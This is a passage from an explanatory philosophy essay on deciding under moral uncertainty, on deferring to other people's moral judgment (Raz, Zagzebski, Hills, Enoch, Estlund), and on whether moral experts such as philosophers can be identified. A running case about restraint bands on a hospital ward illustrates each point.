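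### Following the likeliest view

The manager could avoid comparing values by acting on the view he finds most credible. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends a rule of this kind. With a credence of 0.7 in view A, he would use the bands, whatever numbers anyone attached to view B. Gustafsson and Torpman argue that their rule leads to consistent choices over time, and that its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to compare values or expose people to the moral equivalent of a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader worse off.

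However, the advice depends on how the manager counts views. Suppose he realises that view A has three versions, which agree about the bands but disagree about waking patients to give them medicine. His credences in the three versions are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. View B, at 0.3, is now his favourite, so according to the advice he should leave the bands off, although he has learned nothing about restraint.

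Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one if you are certain you will never face a choice where they disagree. But people can rarely be certain of that, so their favourite theory may be one they hardly believe. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 2% credence in one theory and 1% in each of 98 variants of another. She would have to follow the first theory, her favourite, even when all 98 variants oppose it.

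She could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right. That avoids the counting problem, but it still ignores how much is at stake. In another of their examples, Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The table shows the total welfare that matters on each view:

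| | Only human welfare counts | Both count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All to Anne** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Split the dose** | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| **All to Charlotte** | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose looks like the sensible choice, even though it is slightly wrong on both views and so has no chance of being the right act. Each of the other options risks a grave wrong to avoid a small one. This is a strong reason to consider stakes as well as probabilities.

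### Rescaling and voting

Another approach is to put the views on a common scale even if nothing in them supplies one. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available act as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad, so that no view has an unfair advantage. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that class nearly all acts as either permitted or forbidden. On such a view, an ordinary lie is about as bad as any act can be, so Lockhart's method could treat it as equal to the worst catastrophe on a rival view.

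They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the acts' values from their mean. This measures how spread out all the values are, not just the two extremes. The manager would stretch or shrink each view's values until the variances matched, then work out expected choiceworthiness as before.

But if he rescales using only the two options on the ward, the gap between them becomes the same size on both views. Since he has more credence in view A, he should then use the bands, even though restraint was a grave wrong on view B and only a small benefit on view A before the rescaling.

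Adding an option that nobody wants can then reverse the advice. Suppose staff could also sedate the man, which is worth −10 on view A and −20 on view B. After rescaling, restraint is better than no restraint by 0.20 on view A and worse by 1.22 on view B. Weighted by credence, restraint is worse by 0.23, so the manager should leave the bands off. Comparing restraint with sedation does show the manager that restraint offers only a small benefit by view A's own standards, but he would get different information from a different option that he was never going to choose.

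He could rescale over all possible decisions instead of just this one. That might preserve the difference between grave and trivial choices, but someone would have to decide which possible acts to include and how much each should count.

For moral views that only rank acts, without giving amounts, MacAskill and colleagues favour the Borda rule from voting theory. Under each view, an act earns points for the number of alternatives it beats, and the rule weights those points by credence in that view. This is reasonable when only rankings are available, but the rule ignores any further information, such as how much better one act is than another. In Susan's second case it produces a three-way tie, because it treats the one-point gap between helping Anne and splitting the dose the same as the 49-point gap between splitting it and helping Charlotte.

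### Parliaments and bargains

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop one version, in which the delegates bargain rather than vote. The mathematics comes from the economist John Nash. With the manager's credences, the delegates would agree on the option with the highest value of:

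(gain on view A)<sup>0.7</sup> × (gain on view B)<sup>0.3</sup>

Each gain is the option's value minus the value of what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. Dividing view B's values by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so it can't change which option wins. The manager therefore doesn't need a common unit.

Bargaining also tends to favour compromises. Suppose staff could fit a soft tray that slows the man down but that he can push aside. On a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, the tray scores 0.7 on both views. If failure to agree would leave each view with its worst option, the product is 0.7 for the tray and 0 for both the bands and no restraint. The model also allows lotteries between options, but the tray is still chosen if the manager's credence in view A is anywhere from 30% to 70%.

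Without the tray, everything depends on what would happen if the delegates failed to agree:

| If the delegates fail to agree | What the manager should do |
|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst option | Restrain with a 70% chance |
| Nobody restrains the man | Never restrain |
| Staff carry on as usual | Always restrain |

In the second row, any restraint would be a loss on view B, so its delegates would refuse it. In the third, view A's delegates would refuse any change. But the delegates are imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) acknowledge this difficulty in an earlier draft and consider several possible starting points. On the ward, whoever chooses the starting point effectively makes the decision. Using current practice as the starting point would be especially convenient for the manager.

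The 70% chance is also unappealing, since the man would hardly see being tied up at seven meals out of ten as a compromise. Proportional division makes more sense for things that can be divided. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version of bargaining that gives each view resources in proportion to credence. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between global health charities and charities that help future people, who might split her money 60–40 to match her credences. The manager could split his training budget that way, but at any one meal he has to either tie the man up or not.

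In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt described bargaining as somewhat less prone to domination by tiny credences when stakes are enormous, but tentatively judged it inferior to expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, they considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than a version of expected choiceworthiness that compares views by their structure, as variance rescaling does.

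### Whether moral doubt changes what one ought to do

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the search for a rule. MacAskill and colleagues present them as holding that what the manager ought to do depends on which moral view is correct, not on how confident he is in each. On this position, if the bands are wrong, he ought not to use them, even if he is certain that they are fine.

Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like the man's fear, and that caring about avoiding wrongness for its own sake is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both. Someone who didn't mind whether she was acting wrongly would have no reason to change her concerns if she discovered that she was. Weatherson also allows that people may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. By the same reasoning, the manager could leave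 the bands off because they might be cruel, but he would still have to weigh possible cruelty against possible neglect.

Both critics also object that this kind of rule leads to a regress. If the manager needs a rule because he is unsure about morality, he may need another because he is unsure about the first rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that nobody has doubts at infinitely many levels, and that every theory has to apply some principle whether or not people believe it. That seems enough to stop the regress, but it doesn't remove the manager's doubt about the first rule, which is reasonable given how much the rules disagree about the ward.

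Harman's main concern is blame. She argues that someone who believes a wrong act is required cares too little about the features that make it wrong, so a false moral belief is no excuse. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody, and give Hitler as an example. They think the case is different when someone has honestly done her best to find out what is right, as Susan has.

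Huckleberry Finn is a harder case for MacAskill and colleagues. He believed that helping Jim escape was stealing, so their rule would have favoured handing Jim over, yet he acted well by ignoring it. They respond that we can assess people by whether their choices fit their moral beliefs or by whether they respond to what really matters. Huck does badly by the first standard and well by the second.

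This distinction seems right. The manager needs guidance that takes account of his doubts, because "do whatever is actually right" is no more use to him at noon than "prescribe whatever will actually cure the patient" is to a doctor. But following a sensible rule can't make a cruel act acceptable. If the bands are cruel, the man tied to the chair has a complaint, however carefully the manager calculated.

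### Deciding when the credences are doubtful

Calculating expected choiceworthiness also requires credences, and the manager bases his on judgments that his staff shortage may have distorted. Suppose restraint is worth +1 on view A and −3 on view B. If he is 90% confident in view A, the expected choiceworthiness of restraint is +0.6. If he lowers his confidence to 54% to allow for his stake, it is −0.84. His stake could also distort the values, leading him to assign −3 when the correct value is −10, or keep him from considering some view at all.

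Even when they have no stake in the answer, people tend to be overconfident. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies used questions with checkable answers, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to do better on moral questions.

The manager can rely less on exact numbers by looking for an option that is at least as good on every view and better on one. If an extra volunteer at lunch would prevent as many falls as the bands without tying anyone up, he doesn't need to compare units or decide how confident he is in each view. All the rules above favour such an option, although Gustafsson and Torpman's needed an added clause to do so.

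The manager can also prefer a decision he can reverse. He might leave the bands off at one table for a fortnight, record falls and signs of distress, and set a date to review the results. But a reversible policy can have irreversible effects: if somebody breaks a hip in a fall during the trial, the manager can bring back the bands, but the hip may not fully heal. Keeping the bands on while he decides isn't neutral either, since a frightened man can't get those lunchtimes back. The manager should therefore consider which harms would last under each option, as well as how easily he could change the rule. He will, however, learn more from the trial about falls than about how to weigh them against fear.

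Further evidence is useful only if it could change what he does. With the original figures, he should currently leave the bands off. Finding out for certain which view was correct would be worth 0.7 on average, because there is a 70% chance that he would switch to restraint and gain 1. An adviser who was right 90% of the time, whichever view was correct, would be worth 0.33. One who was right 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if she supported view A, the risk of −10 would still be too high for him to switch.

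MacAskill and colleagues do the same calculation for a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or campaigns against cages for hens. In their example, perfect information about the moral importance of the hens' conditions would be worth $3.7 million. A source that was right 90% of the time would be worth about $2.3 million, and one that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing.

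The manager could start by asking people who have worn the bands. Some patients were confused for only a few days, perhaps because of an infection, and can now describe what it was like. Their accounts can help him judge how frightening the bands are, which matters on both views, and his staffing problem hasn't shaped their memories. MacAskill and colleagues also count lived experience as a source of moral evidence, so these accounts may change how much the manager thinks the fear matters. He should ask before he writes next month's rota, because once he has planned the shifts around the bands he will have another reason not to believe the patients.

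## When one agent should defer to another's moral judgment

Suppose the manager has good evidence, however he got it, that the new nurse judges restraint better than he does. She says the bands are wrong, and he still can't see why. He could believe her anyway, or he could take the bands off on her word without believing her. Her greater reliability counts in favour of both, but it is much less clear that it could give her the right to tell him what to do.

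### Raz's conditions for practical authority

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that nobody should obey a directive merely because someone issued it, since everyone has a duty to act on their own assessment of right and wrong. The most influential reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), and earlier work. He calls his theory the service conception, because on this theory an authority has to serve the people under it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, one person has practical authority over another if two conditions hold:

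- The second person will do better by the reasons that already apply to her if she follows the directives than if she tries to act on those reasons directly. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- The matter isn't one where deciding for herself is more important than deciding well. This is the independence condition.

The manager already has reasons to keep patients safe and not to frighten them, and following the nurse's instructions might help him do both. Authority of this kind depends on the subject and on who is being instructed. The nurse could have it over the manager about restraint but not about the budget, and she could lack it over a geriatrician who knows more than she does.

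A directive can also meet the first condition without coming from anyone wiser. If each nurse acts on her own view of the bands, a patient may be tied up on Monday and free on Tuesday, with nobody planning for either. A shared instruction would prevent this even if its author judged no better than the rest. Raz thinks the ability to coordinate people is a major factor, perhaps the main one, in making political authorities legitimate.

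The independence condition covers choices like friendship. A team of government psychologists might pick better friends for a man called Alf than he would, but it would still be better for Alf to choose. A friend with good taste may know what your mother would like for her birthday, yet it may matter more that you choose the present. In both examples a poor choice does little harm to anyone else. On the ward, if the manager insists on deciding for himself and gets it wrong, the man in the chair suffers. So the condition probably protects fewer moral decisions than personal ones, though Raz's wording does not specify which.

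Wolff might object that a manager who follows the nurse gives up his autonomy. One reply is that he exercises his autonomy, because he has judged for himself that she is more reliable and follows her for that reason.

### Replacing your own reasons

Raz adds that an authoritative directive pre-empts, or replaces, some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. If the nurse has authority over restraint and tells the manager to remove the bands, he shouldn't weigh her instruction against the risk of falls, because she has already considered that risk and he would be counting it twice.

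Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a case. If the manager has to consider those facts anyway to find out whether this case is an exception, pre-emption saves him no work. Raz replies that the manager should make exceptions only when the mistake is clear. If she told him to unfasten the strap holding a patient in a hoist, he could refuse without reconsidering every other question about restraint.

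The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends pre-emption to belief. On her view, someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should believe it too, and the authority's belief should replace their own reasons for and against the claim. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that this reason doesn't depend on what the belief is. If the nurse had thought the bands were fine, the manager would have had just as much reason to agree. He is justified in believing her because he conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely than working it out himself to give him a belief that survives his later reflection. Even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski starts from cases of trusting how someone else forms beliefs, so the authority needn't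 have told anyone anything.

### A better adviser in numbers

Suppose you judge yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70% of the time and your adviser does so 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If your errors are independent, 1,000 questions would turn out like this:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **You right** | 560 | 140 |
| **You wrong** | 240 | 60 |

You and the adviser disagree on 380 questions, and you are right on 140 of them, or 37%. If you always follow her, you are right 80% of the time. If you alternate between her answer and your own when you disagree, that drops to 75%.

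Deferring gives you an advantage whether or not your mistakes are independent of the adviser's. The adviser is right about 100 more questions than you are, and that difference comes entirely from the questions on which you disagree. If you and the adviser never made the same mistake, you would be right in 40% of your disagreements, and the more your mistakes overlap, the lower that share becomes.

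Overruling the adviser therefore improves your accuracy only in the kinds of cases where you are right in more than half of your disagreements. Suppose you overrule her only when you feel certain, which happens in 50 of the disagreements. If you are right in 35 of those, your accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If you are right in 15, it falls to 78%. Feeling certain is a poor way to decide when to overrule her, given how often people are wrong when they say they are 98% sure. It might be better to overrule her when she stands to gain from her answer and you don't.

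Pre-emption works less well as a rule about how confident to be. In the table, when you and the adviser agree, you are both right 560 times out of 620, or 90%. When you disagree, she is right 63% of the time. If you ignored your own view, you would be 80% confident in both cases, which is too low when you agree and too high when you disagree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises this problem for cases where the authority and the other person already share a belief, perhaps for the same reasons.

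Whether someone adopts an adviser's judgment or weighs it against his own can change what he should do. Suppose restraint is worth +1 if it is justified and −3 if it is wrong. The manager should then use the bands only if he is more than 75% sure that they are justified. He starts with even odds, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time approves of them. If he adopts her view and ignores his own, he is 80% sure and uses the bands. But if his own judgment, which is right 70% of the time, was against them, weighing both should leave him only 63% sure, so he should leave the bands off even though her verdict is still more likely to be right than his.

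### Whether morality is different

The points so far apply equally to non-moral questions. Yet people who would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer often find it odd to take her word on whether eating them is permissible. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) introduces the puzzle with this contrast. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He thinks something would be wrong with people who simply accepted its answers, even if they knew it was reliable.

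Howell separates several kinds of deference, and people object to some much more than others. If the manager believes the nurse about the bands because she knows how many patients fell last year, he is deferring about facts. He could instead defer to her about what follows from values he already holds, when he can't see whether safety or dignity should take priority. The most troubling kind is foundational deference, where he accepts a new value from her, for example that a confused man's fear matters at all.

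The case for deference starts with the people a mistake would harm. *A defense of moral deference* (Enoch 2014) argues that, other things being equal, people are morally required to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If an adviser would cut the manager's risk of error from 30% to 20%, he needs a good reason not to follow her. *Moral Deference*, a version of the same paper, concludes that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and sometimes obligatory. A manager who kept the bands on while he worked out the question himself would put his own moral development ahead of relieving the patient's fear.

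Sliwa, in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), argues that relying on others is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere. People do it all the time when they ask for advice. In one of her examples, which *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* recounts, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's parents have offered less than half of what it will cost, and the couple wonder whether it is fair to ask Tom's richer parents for more. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust, and hardly anyone would think less of them for doing so.

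Deference looks much worse in another of Sliwa's examples, which appears in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. Sam sees a child drowning in a lake but can't decide whether to ruin his expensive new suit, so he phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. It is strange that Sam needed to ask, but given that he didn't know, phoning was better than guessing. Moral deference may seem odd partly because of examples like this one, in which any decent person would already know the answer.

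Both defences treat deference mainly as a way to make up for a weakness. *The non-remedial value of dependence on moral testimony* argues that deference also helps close relationships flourish. If a husband refused to believe that his joke was unkind until his wife had proved it, their marriage would have a problem even if he ended up with the right answer.

### What deference leaves out

Hills's main objection is that people should use moral understanding to reach their own verdicts. Understanding why something is wrong takes more than knowing that it is, and Howell quotes her list of the abilities involved. Someone who understands why the bands are wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the facts about the man that the bands are wrong, and if she is told only that they are wrong, she can identify the facts that make them wrong. She can also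 do both in similar cases.

Deferring may give the manager a correct verdict about the bands but none of these abilities, and patients could be harmed as a result. Suppose he takes the bands off because the nurse told him to, and the following week he has staff wedge the man's chair against the table. If the bands were wrong because they kept the man from getting up, the manager has repeated the wrong without noticing.

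Sarah McGrath, who defends moral perception, thinks the oddness of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are objective moral facts and some people know more of them than others, asking the people who know more should be as ordinary as asking a chemist about chemistry. She suggests that deference may seem odd partly because nobody can independently check who gets morality right. That would explain why people hesitate to defer in practice, but Howell thinks it can't be the whole explanation. His imagined app seems troubling even if we stipulate that it is reliable. He also describes a man with amnesia who learns that he used to think abortion was wrong. The man has no special reason to distrust his former self, yet it would be strange for him simply to adopt the belief.

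Howell doubts that understanding is the whole explanation either. He describes Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad, and once it answers, he can explain and apply the verdict as well as anyone. Ursula can't explain much and struggles to follow other people's theories, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. She doesn't have several of the abilities on Hills's list, but Howell finds something admirable in her that Urkel lacks.

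His own explanation is that a belief someone holds by deference tends to be cut off from the rest of their character. A person who is indifferent to opera can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work and still have no wish to hear it. In the same way, the manager could learn from the nurse that the man's fear matters and remain unmoved when he sees it. A kind person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, and testimony usually supplies only the belief. (Howell rejects the simpler complaint that people who defer act for the wrong reason. If Sally learns from her priest that lying is wrong, she can tell the truth because lying is wrong, and not because the priest said so.)

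These objections are weaker than they seem as advice about what to do. Howell criticizes the person who defers, but he allows that deferring may almost always be the right choice for someone who can't learn the answer another way without a substantial burden. Enoch would therefore have little reason to disagree with him about what the manager should do when lunch arrives at noon. Hills and Howell give the manager a reason to ask the nurse that afternoon what she saw, but not a good reason to keep the man tied up until the manager understands her answer.

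### Being right and being in charge

Someone can believe the nurse, or choose to follow her advice, without owing her obedience. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Even if someone knows better than everyone else what ought to happen, others can still ask why she should be in charge. Estlund thinks a justification for power over people has to be acceptable to all reasonable (he says "qualified") points of view. Since reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, a claim to rule based on expertise fails this test even if the expertise is real.

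Raz's first condition seems to grant authority where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them, because he is so incompetent that obeying them will slow production more than refusing would. He acts more in line with his own reasons by following their orders, yet it sounds absurd to say the Nazis have authority over him.

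The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a milder example. A client would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions, but if she ignores them she hasn't wronged the adviser, who has no standing to demand that she comply. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that the benefits of treating someone as an authority are the wrong kind of reason to think she is one. Raz answers that a person can have a duty to follow a directive without owing it to whoever issued it. He could also say that the client's finances fall under the independence condition, or that she is free not to care about money. That last reply is harder to apply to the manager, because he isn't free not to care whether patients suffer. If the nurse is right, the manager has a duty to take the bands off, but he owes it to the man in the chair, and her being right doesn't mean he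 owes her anything.

Consent could supply what is missing. By taking the job, the ward staff agreed to follow the manager's instructions within limits, which is why he can assign them to mealtimes even if he does it badly. The patients made no such agreement. David Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man carried onto a ship against his will. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority, because he could leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Similarly, a confused man who stays in his chair hasn't consented to the band.

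If authority always required consent, though, anyone could escape it by refusing, even for bad reasons. Estlund imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. If the passenger refuses to recognise her authority, Estlund thinks he is bound by it anyway, because refusing was wrong. This is plausible in an emergency, when somebody has to coordinate the rescue and she is the obvious person. It would be a poor model for a nurse who wanted standing power over how everyone on a ward treats patients, because there is time to argue with her and consider other arrangements.

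In Darwall's account, accountability runs from the person who must obey to the one who may demand obedience, but people under an authority usually want it to run the other way as well. Nathan Adams, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, adds to Raz's conditions that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have to do. People also have a practical reason to want an authority to answer to others. The nurse built her record while colleagues could contradict her. If they had to obey her, they might stop telling her when she was wrong, and her old record would no longer show how reliable she was.

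A fair procedure can give people a reason to go along with a decision they think is mistaken. Suppose the staff vote on the bands and the new nurse loses. If she overrules the result, she treats her own judgment as counting for more than everyone else's. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception can't explain how democratic decisions could bind people independently of the good they do. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also concludes that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. But a vote among the staff is fair only to the staff. It may settle which of them gives way, but it can't answer a complaint from the patient, who had no say and has to wear the band.

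### One adviser or many judges

Voting might also produce better answers. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about an odd number of judges who vote on a yes-or-no question. If each is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the number of judges grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. If each judge is right less than half the time, that chance approaches zero.

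With five judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The same calculation gives the other figures below:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

An adviser who is right 80% of the time is more reliable than the majority vote of five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, and it would take 17 such judges to match her. But if the five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is more reliable than she is, even though each of them should defer to her when judging alone. The best policy in that case is to follow the adviser unless at least four of the five disagree with her, which gives the right answer about 88% of the time.

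That works only if the five judge for themselves. If they all ask the adviser first and vote as she says, the majority is right 80% of the time and the vote adds nothing. Deference can therefore improve each person's verdict while making the group's worse. People who want to act on the adviser's judgment could still write down their own opinion before they hear hers.

Shared bias is a more serious problem, because people may not know that they have it. Suppose five nurses trained on the same ward. On half of the questions they face, each is right 90% of the time. On the other half, their training misleads them and each is right only 30% of the time. Each nurse is right 60% of the time overall, as in the second row of the table, but the majority of five is now right only 58% of the time. With more nurses from the same ward, its accuracy would fall towards 50%, since a large majority would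 be right about nearly all of the first half and wrong about nearly all of the second. On the second half, about 70% of the nurses would agree on the wrong answer, so even a clear majority could be mistaken. (Estlund doesn't rest his case for democracy on Condorcet's theorem.)

When members of a group make the same mistakes, the manager may gain more from consulting less reliable judges whose mistakes have other causes. Suppose the ward's nurses always agree with one another and are right 70% of the time. However many of them he asks, he learns no more than from asking one. If he counts them as a single vote and adds a physiotherapist and a former patient, who are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the majority of the three will be right about 74% of the time.

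## Whether human moral experts can be identified

Even if someone judges restraint better than the manager does, he still has to identify her. He could easily check a weather forecaster's record. If she gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. But if an adviser tells him that the bands are cruel, he can compare her verdict only with other moral verdicts, such as his own or the veteran's, which are the ones he wanted help with.

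The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the difficulty of identifying moral experts the credentials problem. A moral expert could recognise another expert but doesn't need one, while people who do need an expert don't know enough to tell whether the advice they get is correct. Patients face a similar problem with doctors, but they can at least see whether a doctor's patients recover.

Sarah McGrath thinks the difficulty of identifying moral experts affects moral knowledge. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains that she assumes peers should become less confident in their views when they disagree, and that people should treat others as moral peers because they have no independent way to identify who has better moral judgment. If she is right, someone who holds a controversial moral view has no reason to think that their opponents are more likely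 to be mistaken than they are.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that people who favour gender equality and marriage equality are now in a position to reject McGrath's claim about those two issues. McGrath had already conceded to another critic, Nathan King, that her claim need not have been true at every time in history. This matters because if people could once tell which side was more likely to be wrong, they must have had some way of telling.

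### Ways to check a moral adviser

The manager could start with cases that everyone accepts, such as whether a nurse may slap a patient for spilling his soup. Suppose a moral expert gets 99% of such cases right and an ordinary person gets 95%. The expert would get 20 in a row right about 82% of the time, and the ordinary person about 36% of the time. If the manager began with even odds that his adviser was an expert, a perfect score would raise his confidence to only 70%. A wrong answer is more informative, since an ordinary person is five times as likely as an expert to give one. So clear cases are better for ruling advisers out than for choosing between those who remain, and someone who does well on them may still do badly on the bands.

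He could also look for people whose unpopular views later won acceptance. The Greek critics of slavery are an example, but their vindication came far too late to help anyone in Athens decide whom to believe. Looking backwards can also turn up impressive records that are due to chance. If 1,000 people each took sides in five moral disputes by tossing a coin, about 31 would be right every time. And vindication here means that later people agreed, which is good evidence only if the change of mind passes a test like Anderson's, by removing a known source of bias.

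Freedom from known biases is easier to check in advance. The manager can tell that he has to solve a staff shortage and the new nurse doesn't, even if he doesn't know whether the bands are wrong. But a coin toss would also be free of this bias, so a lack of bias is useful only in someone who also has some ability to judge. The nurse may also have biases that nobody has thought to look for.

Finally, he could ask for her reasons. If he can follow them to her conclusion, he no longer needs to defer to her, but often he can check only part of what she says. Suppose she claims that the man stops plucking when staff loosen the band, and that she would object to the same treatment of a patient she disliked. He can watch whether the man stops, and ask her about some patients she dislikes. If she is right about what he can check, he has some reason to trust her about the rest, but a person who argues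 well can give good-sounding reasons for almost anything.

These checks all rely on some moral beliefs, at least about which cases are clear and which influences distort judgment. This is unavoidable, but the checks can still work because the manager and the adviser can agree about those things while disagreeing about the bands.

### Moral philosophers

Moral philosophers spend their careers on moral questions, and Peter Singer argued in 1972 that they are the experts in ethics. Others have since developed this into the expertise defence. Its defenders accept that irrelevant factors sway ordinary people's intuitions, but think that philosophers' training makes theirs much less vulnerable. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to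 it, though they differ over what it consists of. These philosophers were judging the value of their own training, so their answers call for the same caution as any self-assessment.

If philosophers are moral experts, the order in which they see cases should affect their judgments less than it affects other people's. Researchers can test this without knowing which moral verdicts are correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups about equally.

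To test whether more time or specialization would help philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

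The ethics specialists showed no sign of being more consistent than the other philosophers. Participants rated the familiar case of diverting a trolley and another in which someone pushes or drops a person into its path. When the diversion case came first, 26% of the specialists rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Only 99 specialists contributed to this comparison, and the difference between the two groups could be chance, so the results don't show that specialising in ethics makes people less consistent.

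Philosophers' choices also depended on wording. In a version of the disease problem, 79% of them chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Participants who claimed expertise on framing effects showed them too. Answers were closer to an even split when participants saw a problem second rather than first. This is evidence against the explanation that they read "200" as "at least 200", because the wording should then have had the same effect in either position.

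### A striking result that may not be real

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, reported something odder. Their participants read about a traveller who comes upon soldiers preparing to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the rest if the traveller kills one of them. For some participants the traveller was "you", and for others he was a man called Jim. The table shows how many thought the traveller had an obligation to shoot:

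| | "You" | "Jim" |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional philosophers** | 36% | 9% |
| **Undergraduates** | 19% | 53% |

The wording swayed both groups, but in opposite directions. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern in philosophers' answers to a trolley case. 89% of the philosophers said that diverting the trolley was permissible when the person at the switch was "you", compared with 64% when he was called John. In an earlier study, 65% of undergraduates had said it was permissible for "you" and 90% for John.

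A defender of philosophers could say that it matters whether the case is about Jim or the philosopher judging it, because philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's. Tobia and colleagues answer that the defender would then have to show both that philosophers do trust their own motives more and that they are right to.

A bigger problem is that the effect may not exist. Only 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates answered the question about the villagers, split between the two wordings. In a blog post, Schwitzgebel (2012) described unpublished pilot data on a similar hostage case, with about 200 philosophers reading each version. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they rated the killing 3.9 on average when "you" did it and 4.2 when a woman called Nancy did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thousands of people without graduate degrees averaged 4.3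 for both versions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that Tobia and other colleagues later replicated the effect, but Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested it in a larger study and concluded that it is "probably a non-effect" in both philosophers and laypeople. On balance, it would be unwise to treat this result as evidence against philosophers' expertise.

Horvath and Wiegmann also found the best evidence in philosophers' favour. They tested ethicists and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man on a pier can shout to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should shout when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The ethicists showed no significant effect. But the wording of the disease problem still influenced them, and across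 all five scenarios the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. They also point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments where the ethicists would do better.

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against studies like these. Answering a questionnaire is different from doing philosophy. An ethicist who writes about a case may spend months comparing it with others while her colleagues look for mistakes, and a 15-second delay allows for very little of that. She might therefore reach better conclusions than other people even if her first impressions are no better. But this defends her published arguments, which the manager can read and assess, and gives him little reason to trust her immediate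 reaction to the bands when she visits the ward.

Training can also make philosophers agree without making them more perceptive. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a study that followed philosophy students for three and a half years and found no sign of a special skill at judging cases. The researchers suggest that students learn the standard verdict on each famous case and adopt it, often without much thought. Because the study followed undergraduates rather than professional philosophers, it may have missed a skill that takes longer to develop.

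### How ethicists behave

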